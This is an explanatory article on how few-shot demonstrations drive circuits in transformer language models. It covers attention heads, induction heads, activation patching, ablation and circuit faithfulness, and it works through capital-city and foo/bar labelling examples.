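# How Few-Shot Demonstrations Activate Circuits in Language Models

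## Few-shot prompts, attention heads and circuits

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to the model. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities. After training, a user can write a few worked examples into the prompt, add an unsolved case and read off an answer, often for a task that nobody trained the model on specifically. Brown and colleagues introduced the concept in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3.

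*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) writes the definition in symbols. D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)} is a set of n demonstrations, each an input with its output. The query Q is a new input, and F(D, Q) is the model F's answer. The weights of F are the same whatever D contains, so any effect of the demonstrations has to arise while the network is running on that prompt. A prompt with n demonstrations is called n-shot, and "few-shot" covers anything from a couple to a dozen or so.

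### Two prompts

Two small prompts will serve as examples throughout. One is a list of countries and capitals:

```
France	Paris
Japan	Tokyo
Kenya	Nairobi
Peru	
```

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google, on prompts that pair countries with their capitals, separated by a tab, and end on the tab after a query country such as "Peru". The smallest version, with two billion parameters (weights), named the right capital for 80 per cent of queries after one demonstration, 90 per cent after three and 88 per cent after ten. With 100 test queries, the last two figures are hardly distinguishable. Extra demonstrations helped far more on another task, capitalising a lower-case word, where accuracy was 39 per cent with one demonstration, 97 with three, 80 with five and 99 with ten. Accuracy did not rise steadily, but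 three demonstrations clearly supplied something that was missing from one.

The other prompt attaches invented labels to sentences. It is adapted from one in Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*:

```
The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar
We laughed all the way home -> foo
A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo
The heating broke on the first night -> bar
I would not go back to that place ->
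```

The right answer is "bar". Gao and Gao ran prompts of this kind, with up to twelve demonstrations, on three open models of three to four billion parameters: Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face and Llama-3.2-3B from Meta. They scored each prompt by its margin, which is the log-probability the model gives the correct label minus the log-probability it gives the wrong one. Margins are measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A margin of 2 nats means the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the wrong one.

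The prompts differ in where the answer comes from. Peru and Lima often appear together in training text, so the demonstrations only need to show that the task is to name capitals. The use of "foo" to mean a pleasant evening doesn't appear in training text, so the model has to get that pairing from the prompt. This makes invented labels useful for ruling out memory. Researchers have long debated whether in-context learning is learning or only a way of locating an ability the model already has from training. The capital list looks much more like locating, but at least one part of the foo/bar task, the meaning of the labels, cannot have come from training.

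### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that works on tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. In one common scheme, "Ralph" is a single token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", otherwise. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-4B).

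Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector h after layer ℓ is

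h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

Because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, the vector at any layer is the original token vector plus everything the layers below have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own but keeps what one layer adds available to later layers unless another layer cancels it. At the last position of the prompt, a final matrix converts the stream into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the probabilities of the next token.

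Since the MLPs work on one position at a time, "Paris" or "foo" can affect the prediction at the end of the prompt only through attention. In these models, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions, so a demonstration can change how the model represents later demonstrations but not earlier ones.

### What an attention head computes

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. Qwen3-4B has 32 per layer, or 1,152 in all. Every head has its own weight matrices, and with them it computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. (The query of a head is a different thing from the query of a prompt. The clash of names is unfortunate and universal.)

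Take a head at the last position. It multiplies the query vector there with the key vector at each position it can see, number by number, adds up the products and divides by a constant. The result is one score per position. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that are all positive and sum to one:

weight of position j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all visible positions.

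The head uses these weights to average the value vectors, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the stream at the last position. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head reads from, and values determine what it copies from them. Researchers can study these two functions separately.

Some invented numbers show the arithmetic. Suppose that a head at the end of the foo/bar prompt gives the four labels and the very first token of the prompt these scores, and that every other position scores so low that it drops out:

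| Position | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| first token | 1 | 2.7 | 6% |
| "bar" (soup) | 3 | 20.1 | 45% |
| "foo" (laughed) | 0 | 1.0 | 2% |
| "foo" (gorgeous) | 0 | 1.0 | 2% |
| "bar" (heating) | 3 | 20.1 | 45% |

The head's output is then mostly a copy of the value vectors at the two "bar" tokens. If the first token's score rises from 1 to 5 and the other scores stay the same, the first token takes 78 per cent of the weight and the two "bar" tokens together keep 21 per cent. The head then copies much less from the labels, even though the labels haven't changed.

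A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it cannot attend to nothing. The closest it can come is to attend to a position that contributes little to its output. Elhage and colleagues noticed that heads often attend to such a default position when nothing matches, and that the value vectors there are small. This position, now usually called an attention sink, is typically at the start of the prompt.

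### Circuits and composition

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a set of components in the network's computational graph, and the connections between them, that together contribute to a particular behaviour. Researchers often look for a small circuit that can reproduce the behaviour by itself on a collection of test prompts. Circuits can be described at different levels of detail. Gao and Gao use attention heads as the components. Bakalova and colleagues start with parts of the prompt, such as the second country or the third capital, and then ask which heads move information between them.

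The connections are the harder half of the idea, because heads in different layers have no wires running between them. All they share is the residual stream. An earlier head adds a vector to the stream at some position; a later head computes its query, key and value from that same stream; so the earlier output can enter any of the three. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and name each kind after the vector it alters:

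- Q-composition changes the later head's query, and so what the head matches against.
- K-composition changes the key at a position, and so which queries will find that position.
- V-composition changes the value, and so what the head copies once it reads there.

An earlier attention head composes with a later one, affecting what it does, to the extent that it writes to the residual stream in directions that the later head's matrices read. Each head works with vectors that have perhaps a tenth to a hundredth as many dimensions as the residual stream, so it reads from and writes to only a small part of the stream. The later head can therefore easily read nothing that the earlier one wrote.

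### The induction head

The best-understood example of composition is a circuit of two heads that continues a repeated pattern. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, the circuit raises the probability of B. In a simple case where "Paris" came immediately after "France" earlier in the text, the circuit makes "Paris" more likely when "France" appears a second time.

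An early head, the previous-token head, attends from every position to the token immediately before that position. At "Paris", long before the repetition, it attends to "France" and adds to the stream a vector encoding that the previous token was "France". The stream at "Paris" now contains information about both the current token and the one before it.

In a later layer, the induction head at the second "France" forms a query from the current token. Its key matrix reads the part of the residual stream where the previous-token head wrote. The query for "France" therefore matches the key at "Paris", where the previous-token head stored "France" as the preceding token. The softmax puts most of the weight on that position, and the head copies its value, which carries the identity of "Paris". This raises the logit of "Paris". If the text contains no earlier "France", the head attends to the first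 token and has little effect.

The later head depends on the earlier one only through K-composition, which is why the circuit needs at least two layers. A head computes each score from the streams at two positions, the one that reads and the one it might read from. In the first layer, the stream at "Paris" contains nothing about its neighbour, so no score can depend on what came before "Paris". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this by letting each head blend the key at a position with the key at the position before it, which provides the shifted key without an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models, which ordinarily gain little from a longer context, gained a lot.

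Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how complete the two-head account is in two-layer models, in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. He replaced the previous-token head's attention with a rule that always attends to the token before, and this recovered 99 per cent of the performance lost when the head is removed. For the induction head, a rule that attends only to exact matches, or to the first token if there are none, recovered about 65 per cent. Allowing for matches on two preceding tokens added another 10 percentage points. Even in a very small model, then, the standard description leaves out a fair part of what an induction head does.

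### The claim of 2022, and what exact matching leaves out

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers. They studied 34 models during training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly, usually after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and in the same window the model became much better at using long contexts. They measured this improvement by how much lower a model's prediction error was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there, whatever the size of the model.

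"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence as strong for small models without MLPs, where removing induction heads impaired in-context learning. It acknowledges that its evidence for large models is only correlational. The paper measures in-context learning by how much prediction error falls over the length of a text, which is much broader than success on a few-shot task. Induction heads could account for most of that fall without explaining few-shot performance, a distinction later readers have often overlooked. Later removal experiments on few-shot tasks attribute much of the performance to a different set of heads, whose outputs sum to a "function vector" that encodes the task.

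Exact matching has problems with both prompts. In the capital list, "Peru" has not occurred before, so a search for an earlier "Peru" finds nothing. The prompt's last token is a tab, and each earlier tab came right before a capital. An exact induction head at the final tab would therefore match "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Nairobi" equally well and copy a blend of the three. That could help push the output towards city names, and Bakalova and colleagues allow that matching on the separator may play a part like this. But it cannot produce "Lima", which does not appear in the prompt.

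With foo and bar the failure is different, because the right answer appears twice in the prompt. The final arrow matches the arrow before every label, so an exact induction head would narrow the choice to "foo" and "bar" but support both equally. To choose correctly, the model has to treat the query sentence as similar to the complaint about the soup, although the two share almost no words.

Olsson and colleagues recognised this difficulty and suggested that induction heads in large models match a token A to an earlier token A* that is only similar in meaning. In one example, a head in their 13-billion-parameter model passed the strict test on random repeated tokens and also worked on a list of word pairs, each followed by a number for its category. At "January bird", it attended mostly to "April fish", which is in the same category, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. Across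 similar problems, about 65 per cent of its attention went to the correct category. This task is close to the foo/bar task, but the evidence is a handful of examples, and Olsson and colleagues could not work out how such heads did this matching.

A head compares only the vectors it receives, so it can find a label token by the kind of sentence that came before it only if an earlier component has written that information into the residual stream at the label. When the demonstrations pair countries with their capitals and the prompt ends with Peru, finding a similar country such as France does not supply Peru's capital. Something has to carry the country-to-capital relation from the demonstrations to the end of the prompt. All 1,152 heads of a model like Qwen3-4B run on every prompt, with or without demonstrations, but demonstrations can change where those heads attend and what they write.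 Which later components do the demonstrations affect, and how does the signal reach them?

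## How causal tests on a language model work

Attention weights are easy to record, but they don't show whether a head affects the answer. A head that puts 45 per cent of its weight on a "bar" token is clearly reading from it, but what it copies depends on its values, and whether the copy matters to the answer depends on the layers above. Gao and Gao found a clear case of this in Qwen3-4B. With ordinary words such as "animal" and "food" as labels, they found 73 heads outside their original circuit whose removal lowered the margin, and the ones with the largest effects put 40 to 70 per cent of their attention on label tokens that matched the answer. With invented labels, the same heads attended in the same way, but removing them hardly changed anything.

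Probes have a similar limit. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the model's activations, such as the class of a sentence from the residual stream at its label token. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information in a form a simple classifier can recover, but the model itself may never use it. Bakalova and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier account of in-context learning by Cho and colleagues, which relied heavily on probes and on similarity between representations. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether the answer changes.

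### Activation patching

Activation patching takes two prompts and three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which differs from the clean one in a way that should change the answer.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the clean run, and let everything after that point recompute.

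If the third run's answer moves towards the clean answer, the overwritten activation carries some of what distinguishes the two prompts.

Suppose the foo/bar prompt that ends with "I would not go back to that place" gives "bar" a margin of 2.0 nats over "foo". With a cheerful sentence as the query instead, the same margin (still "bar" minus "foo") is −1.0. Now patch the outputs of a group of heads at the final arrow from the first run into the second, and say the margin comes out at 1.1. The share restored is

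(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.1 + 1.0) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 2.1 / 3.0 = 70%.

*Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of memorisation in language models, uses this formula and calls the result "faithfulness". Most work on circuits uses that term for a different test, described below.

A second group might also restore 70 per cent by itself if either group is enough, so the 70 per cent can't be read as this group's share of the effect, with 30 per cent left for everything else. The ratio is also misleading when the denominator is small. If the clean and corrupted margins are 0.1 and 0.0, a patch that shifts the margin by 0.3 nats "restores" 300 per cent. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) traced most of the extreme scores they saw on individual prompts to small denominators. On one prompt for GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, a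 circuit of 31 connections scored within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, and a larger circuit missed it by about 80. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on such prompts than on others. Effects measured in nats don't have this problem because they aren't divided by the difference between the margins.

Researchers can also patch in reverse, replacing an activation in the clean run with one from the corrupted run. The two directions can give different results. If two heads carry the same information, restoring either one brings the answer back, but damaging either one has little effect because the other still works. Gao and Gao mostly patch from a changed prompt into the intact one, so the effects they report are usually drops in the margin.

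### Matched prompts

How much we can learn from a patch depends on what the two prompts have in common. If the corrupted prompt is a completely different text, an activation that restores the answer could be carrying almost any information. Gao and Gao therefore build pairs of prompts, called twins, that match token for token outside one span. The positions line up, so any activation in one twin has an exact counterpart in the other.

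| Change to the prompt | Correct answer | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration's sentence becomes a sentence of the other class, with the same label | Same, but with weaker support | The class of that sentence |
| One demonstration's sentence becomes another of the same class and length | Same | Nothing that should matter (a control) |
| "foo" and "bar" trade places throughout | Reverses | Which label is which |
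| The query becomes a sentence of the other class | Reverses | The class of the query |
| Every repeated label becomes a new one | Same, but harder to retrieve | Whether any label has repeated |

In the first row, "We laughed all the way home" becomes a complaint but its label stays "foo", so the token "foo" is identical in both prompts. Any difference in the model's activations at that "foo" must have come from the altered text through attention. The control in the second row checks that the sentence's class matters, rather than its wording. It moved Qwen's margin by +0.08 nats, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to +0.23.

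The three models are base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The classes differ in topic (animals or food), sentiment, language (English or Spanish), or whether the sentence is a question. Most prompts contain six or twelve demonstrations, half from each class. Another set of prompts has four demonstrations, for studying repeated labels, and another has up to six classes. Gao and Gao compute each effect relative to the intact run on the same prompt. They get the intervals by resampling the prompts 4,000 times.

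Two further controls matter more than the statistics. Whenever the researchers patch or remove a group of heads, they do the same to a random group of equal size from the same layers. They also confirm every group on a new sample of prompts. With 1,152 heads and noisy measurements, the twenty heads with the largest measured effects will rank that high partly by chance, and that chance advantage won't carry over to new prompts.

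The fresh draws come from the same pools of sentences and use the same layout, though, so they cannot show that the circuit survives a change of format. Wu and colleagues searched for GPT-2 small's circuit for subject-verb agreement separately for each prompt, using prompts built on several sentence templates. The circuits fell into two groups by template, with heavy overlap within each group and almost none between them. Their tasks have no demonstrations and their models are old, so the result only suggests that few-shot circuits might also depend on format.

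Researchers can also patch between prompts with different numbers of demonstrations, but the results are harder to interpret because token positions in the two prompts don't line up.

### Following a connection

Patching a head's whole output shows that the head matters, but not which later component uses that output. Path patching narrows this down. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, used it to study off-by-one addition in Gemma-2 9B. The prompt contains sums that are all one too high (1+1=3, 2+2=5) and ends with "3+3=", which the model should complete with 7. A second prompt contains ordinary sums, so the answer is 6.

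They save the activations from both prompts. In the run on the odd sums, they replace one head's output with its output on the ordinary sums and let this change reach only a chosen target, such as the output logits or the value vectors of a particular later head. Then they insert the target's new activation into an otherwise unchanged run on the odd sums. If the answer shifts from 7 towards 6, the path from that head to that target carries part of the "+1".

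Ye and colleagues' method works backwards from the output, one connection at a time. On their scale, 0 per cent means no change and −100 per cent means a full return to ordinary addition. With the logits as the target, one head in layer 39 scored −27 per cent. They then made that head's value the target and found three earlier heads that stood out, all of which attend from a demonstration's answer to the equals sign just before it. One weakness is that they ran this search on four-shot prompts to save computation, and the model gave the odd answer only 33 per cent of the time on those prompts. Their later tests used sixteen demonstrations, with which the model reached 86 per cent accuracy.

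Bakalova and colleagues cut connections between positions. To cut the connection from the first capital to the final tab, they replace the capital's keys and values with those from a corrupted prompt, in every layer and head at once. They use the replacements only when computing attention from the final tab, and they don't replace the final tab's query. Attention from other positions still uses the original keys and values.

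The corrupted prompt used by Bakalova and colleagues replaces the countries and capitals with random words but keeps the same number of tokens and the same separators. Cutting a connection therefore leaves intact whatever information the two prompts share. Cho and colleagues had instead set the connections that run through the separators to zero, seen performance fall, and concluded that these connections carry information about the input. When Bakalova and colleagues cut all the connections through the separators inside and between the demonstrations, performance barely fell in most cases. On their prompts, those connections need not carry anything beyond the fact that a template is present. The two results could both be right, because Cho and colleagues used the word "label" as a separator, while Bakalova and colleagues used a tab.

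Researchers can patch a single head's queries, keys and values separately. For the head that put 45 per cent of its attention on each of two "bar" tokens, new keys at those tokens would change only how much the head attends to them, and new values would change only what it copies from them. A new query at the final arrow would change the match with every position. Patching each separately from the right twin prompt shows whether a piece of information acts through the head's queries, keys or values.

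Gao and Gao add an operation they call holding, in which they fix a later component at its intact value while a patch runs below it. When they took the outputs of twenty upper-layer heads at the query from the twin with a changed sentence, the margin on rare-word labels fell by 1.08 nats. With the inputs to all attention heads in the last six layers held, it fell by only 0.81, and with the inputs to the MLPs there held too, by 0.39. So most of the effect passes through those last layers, and about a third reaches the logits directly. They also steer, which means adding a direction to the residual stream. They set its size from the difference between twins, because an arbitrarily large push can wreck the output whatever its direction. (Tests of function vectors are similar, but add the vector to a prompt without demonstrations.)

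### A patch that cannot fail

In one test, Gao and Gao took a prompt and a copy with "foo" and "bar" exchanged, and patched the keys and values at all label tokens in every layer from one into the other. The patch reproduced the full effect of exchanging the labels in all three models, lowering the margin by 7.18 nats in Qwen, 5.55 in SmolLM3 and 4.92 in Llama. This seems to prove that the label tokens hold everything the model needs.

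The patched run had to give the same answer as the twin. The two prompts differ only at the label tokens, so every other position starts with the same vector in both. In the first layer, each of these positions reads its unaltered neighbours and the patched label tokens. These match what it would read in the twin, so it leaves the layer with the twin's vector. The same argument applies to every later layer, up to the answer, whatever the model has learned. A reviewer pointed this out to Gao and Gao and confirmed it on transformers with random weights.

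The perfect score therefore tests only the patching code. A patch is evidence about how a model works only if it could have failed on a model that worked differently. When Gao and Gao patched the label tokens only in layers 21 to 29 of SmolLM3, success was no longer guaranteed. The patch accounted for 2.94 of the 5.55 nats, which is evidence about where the model reads the labels.

### Removing heads and choosing replacements

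Researchers use ablation to test how a model behaves without a given component. Later layers always receive some vector, so the researcher has to choose a replacement for the real one. One option is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that this value is arbitrary to the model. If a head writes roughly the same vector on every prompt, later layers may depend on that constant part, and zeroing the head removes it along with any information about the task. Mean ablation instead substitutes the head's average output over some set of prompts, while resample ablation substitutes its output on one other prompt.

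Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these on one scale. Take a component with some activation on a true statement and another on a matching false one. At dose +1 the component keeps its own activation, at 0 it sits midway between the two, and at −1 it has the activation from the opposite statement. Any replacement value corresponds to some dose:

dose = 2 × (midpoint − replacement) / (partner's activation − own activation).

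Suppose a component's activation is 4 on the true statement and −2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 1. Zeroing the component on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × (1 − 0) / (−2 − 4) = −1/3, which removes the signal and adds the opposite signal at a third of the strength. On the false statement, zeroing gives a dose of +1/3, which leaves a third of the signal in place. An average over both statements therefore mixes two different effects, and "removal" does not accurately describe it.

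### Redundancy and compensation

Even with a sensible replacement, the effect of ablating one head isn't a good measure of its importance, since other heads may do the same job. The standard example is GPT-2 small completing a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Wang and colleagues identified three heads that copy "Mary" to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three reduces a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

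Gong and colleagues look for such backups by measuring every head's effect with and without the main heads, then ranking heads by how much their effect grows when the main heads are absent. This ranking places a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

Ahmad and colleagues think the components that appear to step in when the main heads are removed were already counteracting the signal from those heads, and do so less once it is gone. This contradicts the description of these backups as dormant until the main heads are removed. To test their explanation, they lowered the signal in steps. The response of a backup that switches on should stay flat for a while and then rise, but they mostly found straight lines. Of 81 downstream directions in four models of seven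 to nine billion parameters, 68 had a reliable slope, and lines through the responses at three steps predicted the responses at the steps in between with a typical error of 9 per cent of the response range. This is evidence against a sharp switch, at least in the range they tested, though they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out some other smooth curve.

Neither team studied few-shot prompts. The earliest few-shot observation covered here comes from an informal 2024 post, *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning*, in which Llama-3-8B had to double a number and add three. The model still gave the answer when every head in layers 10 and 11 was ablated, and heads in layer 13 became strongly active. The post reports no controls, and Ahmad and colleagues' explanation might account for the result as well as backups do.

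Gao and Gao have better evidence that ablating heads one at a time is misleading. Among the heads in Qwen that read from label tokens, removing any one alone raises the loss by at most 0.09 nats. Removing twenty of them together raises it by 0.74 nats on fresh prompts, while removing twenty random heads makes no difference. Adding up the individual effects doesn't solve the problem. For the heads outside the circuit in layers 22 and 23, the individual effects on rare-word prompts sum to −0.01 nats because the helpful and harmful heads cancel, but removing those heads together raises the loss by 0.36 nats. Some heads are harmful in the intact model but not once the others are removed.

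### Necessity, sufficiency and the scores built on them

A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives with it alone. Experiments that establish only necessity are often cited as evidence of sufficiency. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six heads with the outputs those heads produce on ordinary sums, accuracy on the odd sums fell from 86 per cent to zero, and the model did ordinary addition perfectly. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect. This shows that the six heads are necessary, but not that they could produce the odd answers with the other heads disabled.

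Bakalova and colleagues ran the complementary test, keeping only the connections from each input to its output, from the outputs to the final tab, and from the query to the final tab. Earlier work had shown that connections like these matter. With only these connections, the model reached less than 60 per cent of the full model's accuracy on both the capitals and capitalisation tasks.

Whole circuits get three scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness, with everything outside the circuit replaced by averages, as

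faithfulness = (score of the circuit alone − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model − score with everything ablated).

Faithfulness measures how well the circuit performs when everything else is ablated, and a perfect circuit scores 1. Completeness is tested by ablating the circuit and leaving everything else in. The remaining model should do no better than one with everything ablated, so the ideal completeness score is 0 rather than 1. A circuit can be faithful but incomplete if backup components outside it can do the same job. A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary components.

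Papers define the same terms differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for instance, measures faithfulness as the divergence between the output probabilities of the circuit and the model. It also runs a check that is useful but easy to pass, comparing each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. All 75 beat every random set.

A circuit's score also depends on which values replace the ablated activations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, during method development, activation patching gave good scores much more easily than mean ablation but led to less satisfying circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a circuit must stay faithful for every replacement value in a specified range. Nobody has applied this standard to the few-shot circuits described here.

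### Keeping only the circuit

For their hardest test, Gao and Gao kept 67 named heads in Qwen and the MLPs of the last layers, and replaced the output of every other head at the query's arrow. The labels in the prompts were either rare invented words, such as "zorp" and "quil", or short symbols, such as "foo" and "bar". The table below shows the margins that remained, in nats. For the rows with matched prompts, the margins are calculated from the changes that Gao and Gao report.

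| Source of the replacement | Heads kept | Rare-word labels | Symbol labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (intact model) | all 1,152 | +1.14 | +0.55 |
| Average over natural text | 67 named | −0.79 | −0.88 |
| Average over natural text | 67 random | −0.83 | −0.79 |
| Average over natural text | none | −0.82 | −0.81 |
| Another matched prompt | 79 named | +0.67 | +0.27 |
| Another matched prompt | about 79 random | +0.16 | −0.10 |
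| Another matched prompt | none | +0.19 | −0.14 |
| Another matched prompt | 189 named | +2.40 | +1.44 |
| Another matched prompt | 189 random | +0.16 | −0.09 |

If we replace the other heads' outputs with their averages on natural text, the circuit does no better than random heads or no heads at all. A head's average output on natural text is about 2.5 times further from its actual output on these prompts than its average over the prompts is. A thousand such replacements put the residual stream into a state unlike anything the last layers normally receive, and no choice of 67 heads can make up for that. This test therefore can't distinguish a good circuit from a bad one, and the result doesn't count against this circuit.

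When the replacements come from prompts of the same kind, the test does separate named heads from random ones. By then the circuit had grown to 79 heads, because Gao and Gao had removed the remaining heads one at a time and added those whose removal lowered the margin most. They say that the circuit keeps about 60 per cent of the margin on both kinds of label. Dividing the margins in the table gives 59 per cent for rare words and 49 per cent for symbols, while the formula that subtracts the score with no heads left gives 51 and 59. Replacing the other heads with a matched average instead of a single other prompt raises the simple ratios to 77 and 60. A fair summary is that the circuit keeps roughly half to three quarters of the margin.

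Even matched replacements can retain the information they are meant to remove. Gao and Gao's data listed each prompt several times in a row with different labels, and they first took replacement activations from the next row. On the symbol prompts, that row held the same sentences under another pair of labels, so the supposedly uninformative heads received activations that still contained the correct grouping. As a result, the 79-head circuit scored 0.49 nats above the intact model on symbol labels, compared with 0.28 below it with proper replacements. On prompts with ordinary words as labels, the next row had the labels exchanged, and the same mistake made results look worse. The error, which Gao and Gao report themselves, is a good reason to be wary of circuit-only scores from papers that specify their replacements less carefully.

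The 189-head circuit adds 110 heads that matter when the labels are ordinary words, and it outperforms the intact model by a wide margin. The final circuits for the other two models also outperform their intact versions, although Llama's lead on symbol labels is a negligible 0.03 nats. Circuits can do better than the intact model because the heads left out, on balance, made the right answer less likely. When those heads receive activations from another prompt, they no longer specifically lower the probability of this prompt's answer.

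A score like this shows that the named heads can produce the right answer without prompt-specific help from the others at that position, and that 189 random heads can't. It doesn't show that the circuit behaves like the full model. The intact model prefers the correct symbol label by 0.55 nats, and a full explanation has to include whatever keeps that preference from being 1.44. On the formula above, the 189 heads have a faithfulness of about 2.3 for both kinds of label. Wu and colleagues count distance from 1 in either direction as error, and by that standard the larger circuit matches the model less closely than the smaller one. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts models to low-resource languages, reports a related problem in tests with zero ablation. One selection of heads did very well when only those heads were kept in a three-billion-parameter Llama model, yet removing them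 did much less damage than removing the circuit proper. High scores in tests that keep only selected heads can come from redundancy, or from the removal of heads that interfere.

Gao and Gao call their circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. The best support comes from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, where removing the same 189 heads at the query reduced performance by 0.61 nats on symbol labels and 1.00 on rare words. Removing every head reduced it by 0.60 and 1.00. Gao and Gao don't claim that the circuit is minimal. Removing any single head from the intact base model reduces performance by at most 0.14 nats, and they have not run the weaker test that Wang and colleagues proposed, which checks whether each head becomes necessary once certain others are gone.

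All of these replacements took place at the final arrow. All heads ran normally at every earlier position, so the label tokens held their normal contents when the circuit read them. The circuit-only test therefore covers how the model reads the demonstrations from the final arrow, but not how the label tokens came to hold the information that the circuit reads. The evidence for that comes from patching between twins.

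## What a demonstration leaves at its label token

To help with the prediction at the final arrow, the vector at a label such as "foo" has to pick up information about the sentence before it. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that label words gather information from the demonstrations in the shallow layers, and that the deep layers then extract it to make the prediction. (This is not the Wang who traced the Mary-and-John circuit.) They based the proposal on scores of how information flows between positions in a GPT model. Such scores can show that information passes through the label tokens, but not what a label token then contains or how later heads read it.

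### From the sentence to the colon to the label

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, proposed an earlier step, at the token just before the label. They studied Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon at 7 and 40 billion, with four demonstrations per prompt from six datasets of labelled sentences. A typical demonstration is "sentence:", a film review, "sentiment:" and the label "positive", so a colon comes right before every label. In their account, the model encodes the sentence at that colon, merges the encoding into the label token, and at the end of the prompt retrieves the labels whose sentences resemble the query. The first two steps concern what a demonstration leaves behind, and the retrieval step is disputed separately.

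To measure the encoding, they compared the language model's vectors with those of BGE M3, a separate model that turns whole sentences into vectors. For each of 512 texts, they listed the 64 texts with the most similar vectors in each model and calculated the share that appeared on both lists. Unrelated lists would share about an eighth of their texts by chance. At the colon, the overlap in Llama 3 70B rose over roughly the first 28 of its 80 layers and then stayed high.

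The label tokens did worse, even though the measure is biased toward them. "Positive" and "negative" have different vectors from the start, and BGE M3 also places sentences with the same sentiment close together, so the lists overlap more than chance even before the first layer. The colon lacks this advantage because its initial vector is identical in every prompt. Cho and colleagues present this as a correction to *Label Words are Anchors*, arguing that the best summary of a sentence is at the separator, not at the label.

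They also trained a simple probe, which averages the vectors of each class over 256 examples and assigns a new vector to the nearest average. It classified sentences well from the colon's vector alone, so the class is present there in a form that a head's matrices could easily extract.

To test the merging step, they changed the labels to "A", "B" and "C" to reduce the initial similarity, then compared the colon at each layer with the label token at the next layer. The similarity rose slowly, then jumped once the encoding at the colon had levelled off. The number of heads that gave the colon more than five times an even share of the label token's attention peaked in the same layers. That number hardly changed when they attached the wrong label to the sentence.

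This copying isn't specific to labels. Cho and colleagues measured how strongly each token attends to the token before it and found no significant difference between label tokens and the rest. The merging step therefore looks like the ordinary operation of previous-token heads, which here copy from a token that happens to summarise a sentence.

The label token holds information about both the sentence's class and the label itself. A probe trained on colons could recover the sentence's class from the label token whether the label was right or wrong, though less well after layer 35. A probe trained on label tokens recovered the label. The first probe did better at correct label tokens than at the colon, and worse at wrong ones. Cho and colleagues infer that the directions for a sentence's sentiment and for the word "positive" partly overlap, so sentiment and label reinforce each other when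 they agree and interfere when they don't. They think this helps few-shot prompting work despite some wrong labels. If they are right, the reinforcement and interference should be weak for the labels "foo" and "bar", which carry no sentiment.

### A key and a value

These measurements cover similarity, attention and what a probe can recover, so they don't show whether the model uses the merged information. Gao and Gao tested this with their twin prompts, and also studied how later heads read the two kinds of information. They found that the label's identity reaches later heads through the values at the label token, and the class of the preceding sentence through the keys. In the foo/bar prompt, the key at the "foo" after "We laughed all the way home" in effect encodes that a pleasant sentence came before it, and the value encodes "foo".

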